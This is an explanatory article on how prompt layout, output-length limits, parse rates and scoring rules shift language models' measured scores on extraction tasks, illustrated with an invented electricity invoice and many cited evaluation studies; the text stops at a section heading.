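# Elicitation sensitivity: how prompt structure, repetition and incentives change language models' measured extraction scores

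## What an extraction score measures

Elicitation sensitivity is the tendency of a language model's test score to change when evaluators change how they ask for an answer. Elicitation means everything an evaluator does, through prompts, tools or settings, to get a model to show what it can do. In an extraction task, the answer is a fact, a field or a label that the model must take from a supplied text. A low score often means that the model failed to read the text correctly, but the wording of the request, the layout of the page and the rule for marking the reply can also change the score.

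### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Most current models use causal attention, which means the computation at each position can use only that position and earlier ones. If a prompt puts an invoice before the question, the question can't affect how the model processes the invoice, but the answer comes after both and can use both.

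Chat software hides this single sequence. An evaluator usually writes a system message with general directives and a user message with the request. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat template then joins the messages into one sequence of tokens. Control tokens mark where each message starts and which role it belongs to. The template often ends with a marker that opens the assistant's reply, and without it a model may continue the user's message instead of answering. Two models trained from the same base model can need different control tokens, and using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

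The software picks tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how readily it picks unlikely ones. Repeated runs can differ even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 on Qwen3-235B, an open model, produced 80 different texts. They differed because the server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. All 1,000 texts agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". A reply with a few short fields will probably end before the runs diverge, but a long passage of reasoning may not.

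Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its working before the answer. The tokens in the working count toward the same output limit as the answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the small open model Qwen3-8B in this mode with a limit of 256 tokens. The working used all 256, the answers had a mean length of zero, and accuracy was 8.4%. Older prompting habits can also interfere with reasoning. Evaluators who want JSON, a standard format for named fields, sometimes write the first characters of the reply themselves. Hugging Face warns that on models with a separate reasoning block, this closes the block before generation starts, so the model cannot reason inside it.

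### An invoice with five fields

In this invented example, an evaluator gives a model an electricity invoice and asks for five fields. The table compares one plausible reply with the true values.

| Field | True value | Model's reply | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Calder Electric Ltd | Calder Electric | wrong |
| Invoice number | CE-20417 | CE-20417 | right |
| Issue date | 12 January 2026 | 12/01/2026 | wrong |
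| Due date | 2 February 2026 | (blank) | missing |
| Total due | £84.60 | £84.60 | right |

Under exact match, the simplest scoring rule, a reply counts only if it is the same string as the true value. By that rule the model has two of the five fields right. Most people would give it four, since "Calder Electric" plainly names the supplier and 12/01/2026 is the right date to a British reader, though an American would read it as 1 December. Evaluators therefore often normalise both strings before comparing them, for example by converting every date to one format.

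How strictly to match an extracted value to the correct one is a matter of judgement and depends on the type of data field. Ferguson and Pennington (2026) call for exact matches on identifiers, some tolerance on quantities and equivalence of meaning on names in *ExtractBench*, a benchmark of 35 PDF documents with 12,867 gradable fields. They also want omissions distinguished from hallucinations. Both are failures, but a clerk can spot a blank due date more easily than an invented one.

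Precision and recall help to keep them apart. Precision is the share of returned values that are correct, and recall is the share of true fields that the model returned correctly. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower one. Take twenty such invoices, with 100 true fields in all. The model returns 90 values, of which 72 are correct:

- Precision = 72 / 90 = 0.80
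- Recall = 72 / 100 = 0.72
- F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.72 / (0.80 + 0.72) ≈ 0.76

The model left 10 fields blank and filled 18 wrongly. Each wrong value lowers both precision, because the model returned it, and recall, because the true value is missing.

Not everyone counts this way. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, tested two models on 2,400 synthetic Spanish invoices and put each field into a single class: true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative. A wrong value then seems to count against precision only, which would explain how one of their models, Mistral-small, reached 100% recall with 90.31% precision. Under that rule the worked case has a recall of 72/82, or 0.88, and an F1 of 0.84. The replies are the same and the score is 8 percentage points higher. (A percentage point is the plain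 difference between two percentages.)

F1 also doesn't measure how many invoices were extracted without errors. The 28 faulty fields could all be in 6 invoices, leaving the other 14 fully correct, or they could be spread across all 20.

### From a score to a capability

A score, then, belongs to a model, a prompt, a scoring rule and a set of items together. "Capability" is a claim about the model alone. Getting from the score to the capability takes an inference, and Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, set out what the inference assumes. Most evaluations borrow, usually without mentioning it, the oldest model in educational testing: the observed score is a true score plus random error, and the error averages out over many questions. For language models Jo and Wilson propose something longer:

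φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed result on item i and θᵢ is the ability the evaluator wants to measure. The term s(xᵢ) is the shift caused by the item's phrasing and format, r(h) is the shift from settings such as temperature, and g(c) is the shift from context such as the system message. Only εᵢ is random noise. Testing more items reduces the effect of noise on the average score, but it does little to reduce the other terms when every item uses the same template, because every item is then shifted by much the same amount. Testing a thousand invoices with one bad prompt therefore gives a precise but biased estimate of the model's ability.

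Jo and Wilson recover θ by assuming that phrasing effects average to zero over the natural ways of asking a question. This makes capability an average over prompts. Researchers still disagree about whether to define it that way or as the best result a single fair prompt can elicit.

Test settings can change a score by less than one percentage point or by more than 90. Gómez and Sánchez ran Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro under 19 combinations of sampling settings, and F1 stayed between 77.99% and 78.57%. Some of that range may be run-to-run noise, since they report 77.99% for temperature 0 in this experiment and 78.39% for what looks like the same set-up in another. Verma tested Qwen3-8B, with reasoning mode off, on 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the limit on output length. Accuracy was 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with 1,024.

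Anyone who read the replies would see that the 0.08% score doesn't reflect the model's arithmetic ability, because every reply stopped at the limit. Other effects are harder to notice. Verma used three programs to extract final answers from the same set of replies and got accuracies from 54.59% to 90.37%. The software that runs the model can also change the score. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which one model's accuracy on the same mathematics test varied by 16.6 points across five such programs, with weights, prompts and hardware held fixed.

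### What people do with the scores

One use is to rank models. Rankings would survive all this if a given prompt helped or hurt every model equally, but it does not. In the results of Gómez and Sánchez, Mistral-small beats Gemini 1.5 Pro by 82.92% to 78.39% when the prompt contains no worked examples. With three examples in the prompt, Gemini leads by 97.61% to 96.11%. (The second comparison covers fewer invoice layouts, because the layouts that supplied the examples drop out, but both models faced the same ones.)

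Worked examples add information to a prompt, but a surface variation, which changes only how the information is presented, can also be enough to change how models rank. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character that separates the examples in a prompt, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B, and any of the models compared could rank first, depending on the separator.

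OpenAI's GPT-4o scored from 32.97% with "?" as the separator to 78.59% with "@". The low score is an outlier, more than four standard deviations below the model's mean of 69.30%, so a randomly chosen separator would usually have given a score much closer to the top. Few evaluators check for such variation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmark articles, 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

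A firm that wants to pay invoices automatically has a narrower need. It will run one model with one prompt, so it needs to know how that combination scores on its own documents. A score that someone else obtained under other conditions could mislead it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale, warns that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the software around the model and the amount of computation, and that these often differ from real use. Scores also depend on the documents, and a good result on five-field invoices doesn't predict the result on a document with hundreds of fields. Ferguson and Pennington found that accuracy fell sharply as the list of requested fields grew. On a financial report with 369 fields, none of the models they tried, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced any valid output.

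The third use is to judge whether a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as skill at cyberattacks. A low score is reassuring here, but a careless prompt can produce one even if the model has the ability. Evaluators use the term under-elicitation for a test that draws out less than the model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists careful prompting among the remedies, along with tools and repeated attempts. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

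The EU's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to minimise under-elicitation through methods such as prompt engineering, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A low score is weaker evidence about a model's ability than a high one. A model that keeps getting hard items right can do the task, barring leaked answers and lucky guesses, but a model that fails under one prompt might succeed under another.

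### The 76-point result

Su and colleagues recount that, as early as 2021, Zhao and colleagues found shifts of up to 30% from small changes in prompt structure. Sclar, Choi and colleagues tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), which they presented at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in May 2024. For each task, they sampled ten prompt formats that differed only in features such as separators, spacing, capital letters and option numbering. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. For LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, the gap reached 76 points.

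One of their tasks, which is close to extraction, asks the model to sort a short passage into one of four kinds of stereotype. Deleting the colons after the words "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would average 25%, so the format with colons must have been pushing the model towards wrong labels.

Changing the prompt format also reversed which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points, switching formats gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

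These models date from 2022 and 2023, and four of the six had not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-3.5 had been, but it still showed a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 when Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats per task. In a search of the same size, LLaMA-2-70B had a median gap of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, which is larger than the earlier figure of 76. The medians are a better guide to ordinary practice because each maximum comes from a single extreme task. How well these figures apply to models from 2025 and 2026 depends on which part of the prompt changes, and the following sections cover each part in turn.

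## Fixing the answer format and the scoring rule

An evaluator should fix the answer format and the scoring rule before comparing prompts, because a new prompt can change whether the scoring program can read the answer. Suppose one prompt asks for the due date on an electricity invoice in plain words and another asks for it as a JSON object. Many models wrap JSON in a code fence, which uses backticks to mark text as code. If the scoring program accepts only a bare object, it marks every fenced reply wrong, and the score falls even if the dates are correct.

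The same confusion can make a method look better than it is. In 2026 Li and colleagues published a system that sends each question through its own sequence of a language model's layers, skipping some and repeating others. A small network called a router picks the sequence, and accuracy went up. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, reproduced the work on six models and traced the router's gain to answer format. The router was repairing badly formatted answers, and a single fixed sequence for every question did that better. In their own set-up, with a prompt that already fixed the format, more data and a different search, the router's first choice on every model was simply the ordinary order of layers. (Its top five choices taken together still solved more questions, so the idea may have some merit.)

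### Parse rate

The parse rate is the share of responses from which the scoring program can read an answer. If the program counts unreadable responses as wrong, accuracy splits exactly into two factors:

accuracy = parse rate × accuracy among parsed answers

Suppose a model is right in 90% of the replies that the scoring program can read. Under a prompt with a 90% parse rate, it scores 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%. Under a prompt with a 99% parse rate, it scores 0.99 × 0.90 = 89.1%. The 8.1-point difference comes entirely from the program reading more replies, but someone who saw only the two scores could conclude that the second prompt helps the model find the right answer.

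The second factor, accuracy among readable replies, can misrepresent the model's ability when reported alone, because those replies may not be typical. If a model reasons at greater length on hard documents and reaches its output limit, the readable replies are mostly about easy ones, and their accuracy overstates the model's ability. Comparing two prompts with different parse rates also means comparing them on different documents. Getting the parse rate close to 100% under every prompt avoids both problems.

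With several fields per document, one missing bracket can lose the whole record. In the earlier example, the model returned 90 values from twenty invoices and got 72 right, for a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.72. If two of the twenty replies, typical in other respects, became unreadable and counted as returning nothing, the expected totals would be 81 values returned and 64.8 correct. Precision would still be 0.80, but recall would fall to about 0.65 and F1 from 0.76 to 0.72. When recall drops and precision doesn't, broken replies are worth checking for before concluding that the model overlooks fields.

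Some benchmarks drop unreadable answers from the denominator instead of counting them as wrong. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks on ten models. In one extreme case, Google's Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers out of 1,000 on a task that asks for the root cause of a software vulnerability, and both were right. It scores 100.0% under the benchmark's own rule and 0.2% if all 1,000 answers count. The model scored 70.9% when Berriche and colleagues reran the task with a consistent prompt, token limit and method of reading answers, so neither figure is a sensible estimate. On another benchmark, they rescored saved replies, giving each unreadable one the worst possible mark instead of dropping it. This lowered the scores of nine of the ten models, by a median of 55.9 points.

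Dropping unreadable answers does little harm when there are few of them. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) also excludes them, but they made up only 71 of 102,048 responses, so scoring them differently would change the overall score by less than a tenth of a point. Without the parse rate, a reader can't tell whether a published score leaves out a few answers or many.

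### How readable answers get lost

The most common cause is probably the limit on output length. Verma found that 59.2% of Qwen3-8B's replies to school mathematics problems hit a 256-token limit, and accuracy was 51.55%. With a 512-token limit, 3.0% hit it and accuracy was 92.04%. The truncation rate is a useful warning sign, but it can differ from the share of replies that fail to parse. At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of replies finished, so at least a tenth of all replies must have stated the right answer before they were cut off.

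Berriche and colleagues describe a benchmark that limits output to five tokens, although Microsoft's Azure service requires a limit of at least 16 for GPT-5.4. Azure rejected every request, the scoring program found stray letters in the error messages, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. Another benchmark stops generation at the first line break, which the reasoning model Qwen3.6 produced before giving any answer. Letting it finish and removing the reasoning before marking raised its score by 85.9 points. A third benchmark shows the desired answer format with a literal placeholder in it. Of the ten models, two mostly returned nothing, one copied the placeholder, and one continued writing the instructions.

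One of the audited tasks, which is close to document extraction, asks the model to identify attack techniques, and the scoring program reads only the last line of the reply. A model that works step by step may name the right techniques in its reasoning but leave them off that line. Scores differed by up to 40 points between a bare prompt, one with worked examples and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. Each prompt produced new replies, so the comparison doesn't separate the techniques that models missed from those they named in the wrong place.

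One remedy for reasoning models is to separate thinking from formatting. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of whether models' ecologically sound decisions hold up under pressure, found that short output limits had left roughly 95% of the responses from two reasoning models unreadable. The study then let each model finish reasoning in free text and used a second call, restricted to a fixed schema, to extract the option it had chosen. The share of usable answers rose to between 96% and 100% on every affected model. The second call can also make mistakes, so it helps that the study recorded which method produced each answer.

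Even frontier models often broke the answer format in *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a linguistic reasoning contest. The scoring program compares answers with the key by position, so one missing line can cause every later answer in that row to be marked wrong. Light repairs, such as removing item labels that the model had copied into its answers, raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. The repairs lowered no model's score and didn't change the scores of models with clean output.

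A high parse rate on one task also doesn't guarantee a high rate on another. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching program failed to parse 0.1% of the answers that Apertus-70B, an open model, gave on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. On GPQA, a harder science test, the program failed to parse 21.2% of the same model's answers.

### The Format Sensitivity Index

How much of the effect of prompt format goes through the parse rate? Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, ran an experiment designed to find out. It uses five "wrappers", templates that surround the same question with different formatting and answer instructions:

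- plain, which asks for the final answer only
- JSON, which asks for an object with a single field and no markdown
- structured, which asks for lines of named fields
- structured with delimiters, which puts those lines between explicit begin and end markers
- deliberate, which asks for reasoning followed by a final answer line

Mehta tried each wrapper on 200 questions from each of seven question-answering tasks, with four models and five runs per question, for 140,000 responses in all. The Format Sensitivity Index (FSI) of model m on task t is the gap between its best and worst wrapper:

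FSI(m, t) = max A(m, t, f) − min A(m, t, f), taken over wrappers f

Here A is accuracy. The Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI) is the same range computed on the parse rate. The results below are averages over the seven tasks.

| Model | FSI | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.024 | 0.003 |

Phi-4's accuracy changed by an average of 76 points depending on the wrapper, and Qwen's by about 2. The four models are in the same order in both columns.

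Wrappers differ in length as well as format, and length might affect accuracy by itself, so Mehta padded every prompt with whitespace to a fixed number of characters per task. But models process text as tokens, and tokenizers split whitespace in different ways, so the longest and shortest prompts for a typical question still differed by 4.1% of the average length in tokens. Restricting the analysis to questions where this gap was at most 5% changed the mean FSI only from 0.391 to 0.394, so differences in length don't explain the result.

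Differences in parse rate explain much of the difference in accuracy. Under the JSON wrapper, 85.3% of Phi-4's replies began with a code fence, although the prompt forbade markdown. The program could read 2.8% of the replies, and 0.7% were correct. Across all 140 combinations of model, task and wrapper, the correlation between parse rate and accuracy was 0.825. In Mehta's regression, which had separate constants for each model, task and wrapper, a parse rate 10 points higher went with an accuracy about 8.2 points higher.

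The correlation is partly arithmetic. Unreadable answers count as wrong, so accuracy can never exceed the parse rate, and the identity above implies that accuracy rises with the parse rate at a slope equal to the accuracy among parsed answers. Mehta's slope of 0.819 is roughly what would appear if models got 82% of their readable answers right whatever the wrapper. The correlation therefore doesn't prove that format leaves the underlying answers unchanged, but it does show that the parse rate varied enough in this experiment to outweigh most other effects. Qwen is more informative because its parse rate and accuracy both hardly changed.

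The set-up partly explains the size of the FSI figures. Mehta limited replies to 24 tokens, about one sentence, which leaves almost no room for the reasoning that the deliberate wrapper is meant to elicit. The FSI is also a range, so it depends only on the two most extreme wrappers and tends to grow as one tries more. The models date from 2024, and the tasks are question answering with very short answers, not extraction from documents. Many providers now offer constrained decoding, in which the software blocks any token that would break the requested schema. This should bring the PSI for JSON close to zero, but Mehta didn't test it, and a valid JSON object can still contain the wrong due date.

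### Marking by meaning

If unreadable answers cause most of the sensitivity, a scoring method that can handle any format should remove most of it. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. Where they could, they scored the results twice, once with the benchmark's conventional rule and once with a judge model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge is given the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and decides whether the reply matches the reference in meaning.

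On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve templates under the conventional rule, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, its mean accuracy was 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. (The paper also gives the judged range as 17 points, which is impossible for twelve scores with that standard deviation. A range of 1.7 points would fit.) Model rankings also became more consistent across templates. For four open models, the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when every template puts the models in the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the way evaluators mark answers, and less of it from the models themselves.

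It is hard to tell from these figures how much of the improvement comes from marking by meaning. The conventional rule for the multiple-choice benchmarks was log-likelihood scoring, in which a program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options, without the model writing a reply. Moving to the judge therefore changes two things, because the model now writes out an answer and another model marks it. Verma's results suggest that the writing may matter more. On 1,000 general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-14B scored 21.10% when a program compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position after the chat template. It scored 77.20% when it wrote an answer and an ordinary program, rather than a judge, picked out the letter. The gap between the two methods was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B.

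Results on a benchmark of competition mathematics are consistent with this. Its conventional scoring rule already treats equivalent expressions as equal, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with or without the judge. A rule that fits the replies seems to have steadied the scores, and a well-written program can apply such a rule.

Some sensitivity also remains with the judge. For the same four open models on GPQA, the rank correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. The paper's main figure of 0.90 includes three proprietary models, whose position above the open ones is probably easier to preserve. Averages can also hide changes on single questions. Human annotators marked answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates, using one model for each benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions got the same verdict under every template, but on GPQA only 52% did, so nearly half were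 right under some templates and wrong under others. These changes mostly cancel in an average, but they matter to a firm that needs the right answer for a particular invoice.

In NarrativeQA, the benchmark closest to extraction, the answer is a short phrase based on a long story. The conventional scoring rule counts overlapping words, so "Fifty years" gets half marks against "50 years". A judge is clearly better than that, but it agreed least with the human annotators on this benchmark, at 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. The annotators agreed with one another at only 0.69. Whether a free-text phrase counts as a match is therefore partly a matter of opinion, even with a judge.

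Other comparisons with human marking favour judges over simple pattern matching. *EuroLLM-22B*, a technical report on a European open model, gives MMLU scores for three other models under both methods and under human marking:

| Model | Pattern matching | Judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.00 | 88.67 | 89.00 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 79.00 | 84.00 | 85.00 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 80.00 | 80.00 | 80.00 |

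*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) points out that pattern matching lowered two of the models' scores by about five points each and left Gemma's unchanged, which was enough to put Gemma ahead of Qwen. A better rule doesn't always change the ranking. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) improved how its program read answers in Korean, rescored everything, and found a correlation of 0.99 between the old and new rankings. Rankings are most likely to be distorted when the scoring program fails much more often on some models than on others.

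### When the format is part of the task

A lenient judge can hide real failures. It should accept "eighty-four pounds sixty" as a match for £84.60, but software that requires a number in that field will reject the reply. Berriche and colleagues marked answers by meaning after checking that none of their eight benchmarks set out to measure format compliance. That is reasonable for a test of security knowledge. In extraction, the output often goes straight into a database, where an unreadable record is a failure however well the model understood the document.

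An evaluator can report both a strict score, which is the share of values that the receiving software could use without changes, and a score by meaning, which is the share that the model read correctly. If the score by meaning is much higher, a clearer instruction, a better parser or constrained decoding will probably recover most of the difference. If both are low, the problem is something other than the format. The score by meaning is more relevant to claims about what a model can do, because putting a code fence around a correct answer doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

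The output format can change extraction scores substantially. In *Format Matters*, Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues (2026) asked 13 open models to return their answers as JSON, as XML or as key-value pairs within the text. They used three benchmarks for recognising named entities, such as people and places, and four for understanding spoken requests, for example by picking out a departure city. F1 changed by 2 to 46 points, depending on the model and dataset. Such a difference can come from unreadable replies, wrong values or both, so the parse rate should be reported with F1.

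*Lost in Formatting* (EACL 2026) studies models fine-tuned on the task. In more than 280 experiments, output format alone shifted F1 by over 40% in some cases, and no format was best everywhere. These results may not carry over to prompted models, because a fine-tuned model has seen many examples of the exact format it must produce, while a prompted model relies on the instruction and on whatever formats were common in its general training. Both papers still support testing formats on the model and documents at hand. Lepagnol and colleagues propose doing this on a small development sample before the main run.

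Some output formats add work beyond extraction. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) compares five formats and finds the best average results when the model marks entities within the sentence, using brackets (an F1 of 91.91 on simple entities) or XML tags (91.71). Performance fell sharply when a format required the exact character positions of each entity. Models that process text as tokens have no direct access to single characters, so this format tests counting as well as recognition. In *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025) had small models extract attributes from clinical notes in JSON, XML and YAML. The JSON output could be parsed most often, but parse rates fell as the documents got longer.

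### The set of allowed answers

Even when every reply is readable, the answer categories can make a model look sensitive to wording. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, studied this on hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a research database of American patient records. Murin used three prompts to extract the same fields: a prose description of the task, an instruction to quote evidence before answering, and a questionnaire. Each was run on 1,500 notes with two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at temperature 0 and without a reasoning mode.

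There was no answer key, so Murin measured how often the prompts agreed, using Cohen's kappa. Plain agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others, because two prompts that nearly always say "no" will agree most of the time by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each prompt uses each answer. Suppose two prompts each answer "yes" on 10 notes out of 100 and "no" on the other 90, and both answer "yes" on 5 of the same notes. They agree on 90 notes, so pₒ = 0.90. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of the notes. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.90.

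Seventeen of the fields were clinical flags, such as whether the patient had an acute kidney injury. The allowed answers were "yes", "no" for an explicit denial in the note, and "not documented" when the note didn't mention it. The median kappa between prompts was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one. In a larger pool of 6,500 notes, 68.6% of disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no".

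Murin then merged "no" and "not documented" in the saved answers without rerunning the models. Disagreements fell from 24,523 to 7,688, and on the 1,500 notes the median kappa rose to 0.81 for the small model and 0.91 for the large one. Murin acknowledges that merging categories can only reduce the raw number of disagreements, but kappa could have moved either way, and for a few flags it fell. The models seem to have mostly agreed on what the notes affirmed but differed on when to answer "no" rather than "not documented". The same problem arises with invoices if a field for late-payment charges can be "none" or blank. Unless the prompt and the answer key define the difference the same way, the score partly depends on whether the model guesses the answer key's convention.

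Murin also asked for the main reason for admission, chosen from 47 tags. Changing the prompt changed this tag on 11% to 12% of notes with the large model and on 26% to 32% with the small one. Keeping the prompt and switching between the two models changed it on 46% to 48%. Switching models therefore changed the tag about four times as often as changing the large model's prompt, but less than twice as often as changing the small model's prompt.

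The prompts may also agree more closely than independently written ones would, because an automated procedure had revised the questionnaire prompt to agree with the other two before the main comparison. This cut the disagreements it targeted from 547 to 75. Murin excluded records that failed validation, so the kappas describe only readable records.

Agreement between prompts doesn't show that the tags are accurate. Two prompts can produce the same wrong tag, or different tags that are both reasonable because the note supports two readings. The large model put 26% of its tags in catch-all categories such as "other", compared with 44% for the small model. Nobody checked the more specific tags against the notes, so it's unclear whether the lower share is an improvement.

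### Checks before comparing prompts

Most of these problems are easy to detect if the evaluator saves the full text of every reply. The evaluator should also log the parse rate and the number of replies that hit the output limit for each prompt variant, model and dataset. If two prompts have parse rates of 99.5% and 99.0%, and their readable answers are equally good, the identity implies that the difference can explain at most about half a point of accuracy. If the rates are 99% and 90%, there is little point in interpreting the scores yet.

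Someone should then read the failures, all of them if there are a few dozen and a random sample from each prompt if there are more. A correct answer in an unexpected form calls for a better parser, and a reply that stops in mid-sentence calls for a higher output limit. A reply with no answer is the model's own failure and should count as wrong. After improving its program, *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* counted the remaining failures as wrong. These were irrelevant explanations, missing answers and repeated answer choices.

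Reading some of the successfully parsed replies also helps, because a program can extract the wrong answer. Verma ran three programs on one set of mathematics replies. The one that gave the lowest accuracy looked for phrases such as "answer is" or an equals sign near the end, and it often picked up a number from the middle of the working. A parse rate wouldn't reveal this error, because it counts any extracted number as a success.

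The last check is to rescore the saved replies with a second rule, which needs no new runs of the model being tested. For the invoices, the first rule could be exact match and the second a comparison of normalised values. If one prompt leads by six points under both rules, the scoring rule is unlikely to explain the lead. If the lead disappears under the second rule, the prompts probably differ in how the model writes its answers, not in what it reads from the invoice. The evaluator should choose the main rule before seeing the results, because with two rules and several prompts it is easy to find a combination that favours a preferred prompt.

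## Laying out the task: markdown, plain text, prose or table

After fixing the answer format and the scoring rule, an evaluator still has to decide how to lay out the prompt. The same instructions can go under headings and bullets, on plain lines, in a paragraph or in a table. This choice affects what the model reads, whereas the answer format affects what it writes, and results on one may not carry over to the other. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that asking for structured answers lowers the accuracy of open-weight models but causes little or no loss in most recent closed models. This finding doesn't establish what effect structured instructions have.

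### One instruction in four layouts

Markdown is a light notation in which "##" marks a heading, a hyphen marks a list item and double asterisks mark bold type. An instruction for an electricity invoice might look like this in markdown:

```
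## Task
Extract these fields from the invoice.

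## Fields
- **Supplier**: the company that issued the invoice
- **Due date**: the last day for payment, as YYYY-MM-DD
- **Total due**: the amount to pay, in pounds

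## Missing values
Leave the field blank.
```

Plain text keeps the line breaks and drops the marks:

```
Task
Extract these fields from the invoice.

Fields
Supplier: the company that issued the invoice
Due date: the last day for payment, as YYYY-MM-DD
Total due: the amount to pay, in pounds

Missing values
Leave the field blank.
```

In prose, the same content runs on as sentences:

```
Extract these fields from the invoice: the supplier, which is the
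company that issued the invoice; the due date, which is the last day
for payment, as YYYY-MM-DD; and the total due, which is the amount to
pay, in pounds. For missing values, leave the field blank.
```

A table gives each field its own row:

```
Extract these fields from the invoice.

| Field | Definition |
|---|---|
| Supplier | the company that issued the invoice |
| Due date | the last day for payment, as YYYY-MM-DD |
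| Total due | the amount to pay, in pounds |
| Missing values | leave the field blank |
```

All four versions contain the same three definitions and the same rule for missing values. Converting one layout into another can easily lose content. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) prints an extraction instruction in four layouts, and the version in YAML, a notation built on indented lines, lacks two lines that the others have. A low score for that version could come from the missing lines as easily as from the layout.

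In an extraction prompt, the instructions, the document and any worked examples each have a layout. An evaluator may choose the document's layout without noticing, for example by using a program to convert a PDF into text. Evidence about the layout of one part may not hold for the others.

### Why layout could matter

A model receives headings, bullets and line breaks as tokens in the same sequence as the words, so they can affect its answer. If most of the instructions in its training text came under headings, a prompt with headings may work better because it resembles text the model has already learned to continue well. A line break between the definitions of the due date and the total could help a model that otherwise confuses the two. Markup also adds tokens, which could lower accuracy because models often become less accurate as the prompt grows.

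These explanations predict different results. If familiarity mattered most, common layouts would outscore rare ones nearly everywhere. If boundaries mattered most, most clear separators would score about equally well and running prose would score worst. If length mattered most, the layout with the fewest tokens would score highest, mainly on long documents.

### Early results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

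He and colleagues compared plain text, markdown, YAML and JSON on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their six datasets covered tasks including answering general-knowledge questions, finding entities in financial text, writing code, and translating code between programming languages. Each prompt had a persona, task instructions, examples, output instructions and the user's request, and they aimed to vary only the notation around these parts.

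No layout was consistently best. GPT-3.5's performance reportedly varied by up to 40% on code translation, while GPT-4's varied less. The 40% figure is hard to find in the detailed results, where code-translation scores range from about 66 to 78 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference answer. That is a difference of about 12 points, or 18%.

GPT-4 was sometimes sensitive to format too. GPT-4-32k solved only 22% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, when the prompt was in JSON, because it often returned no code. An evaluator who logged the parse rate would have caught this. Both model families are now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

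### The character between examples

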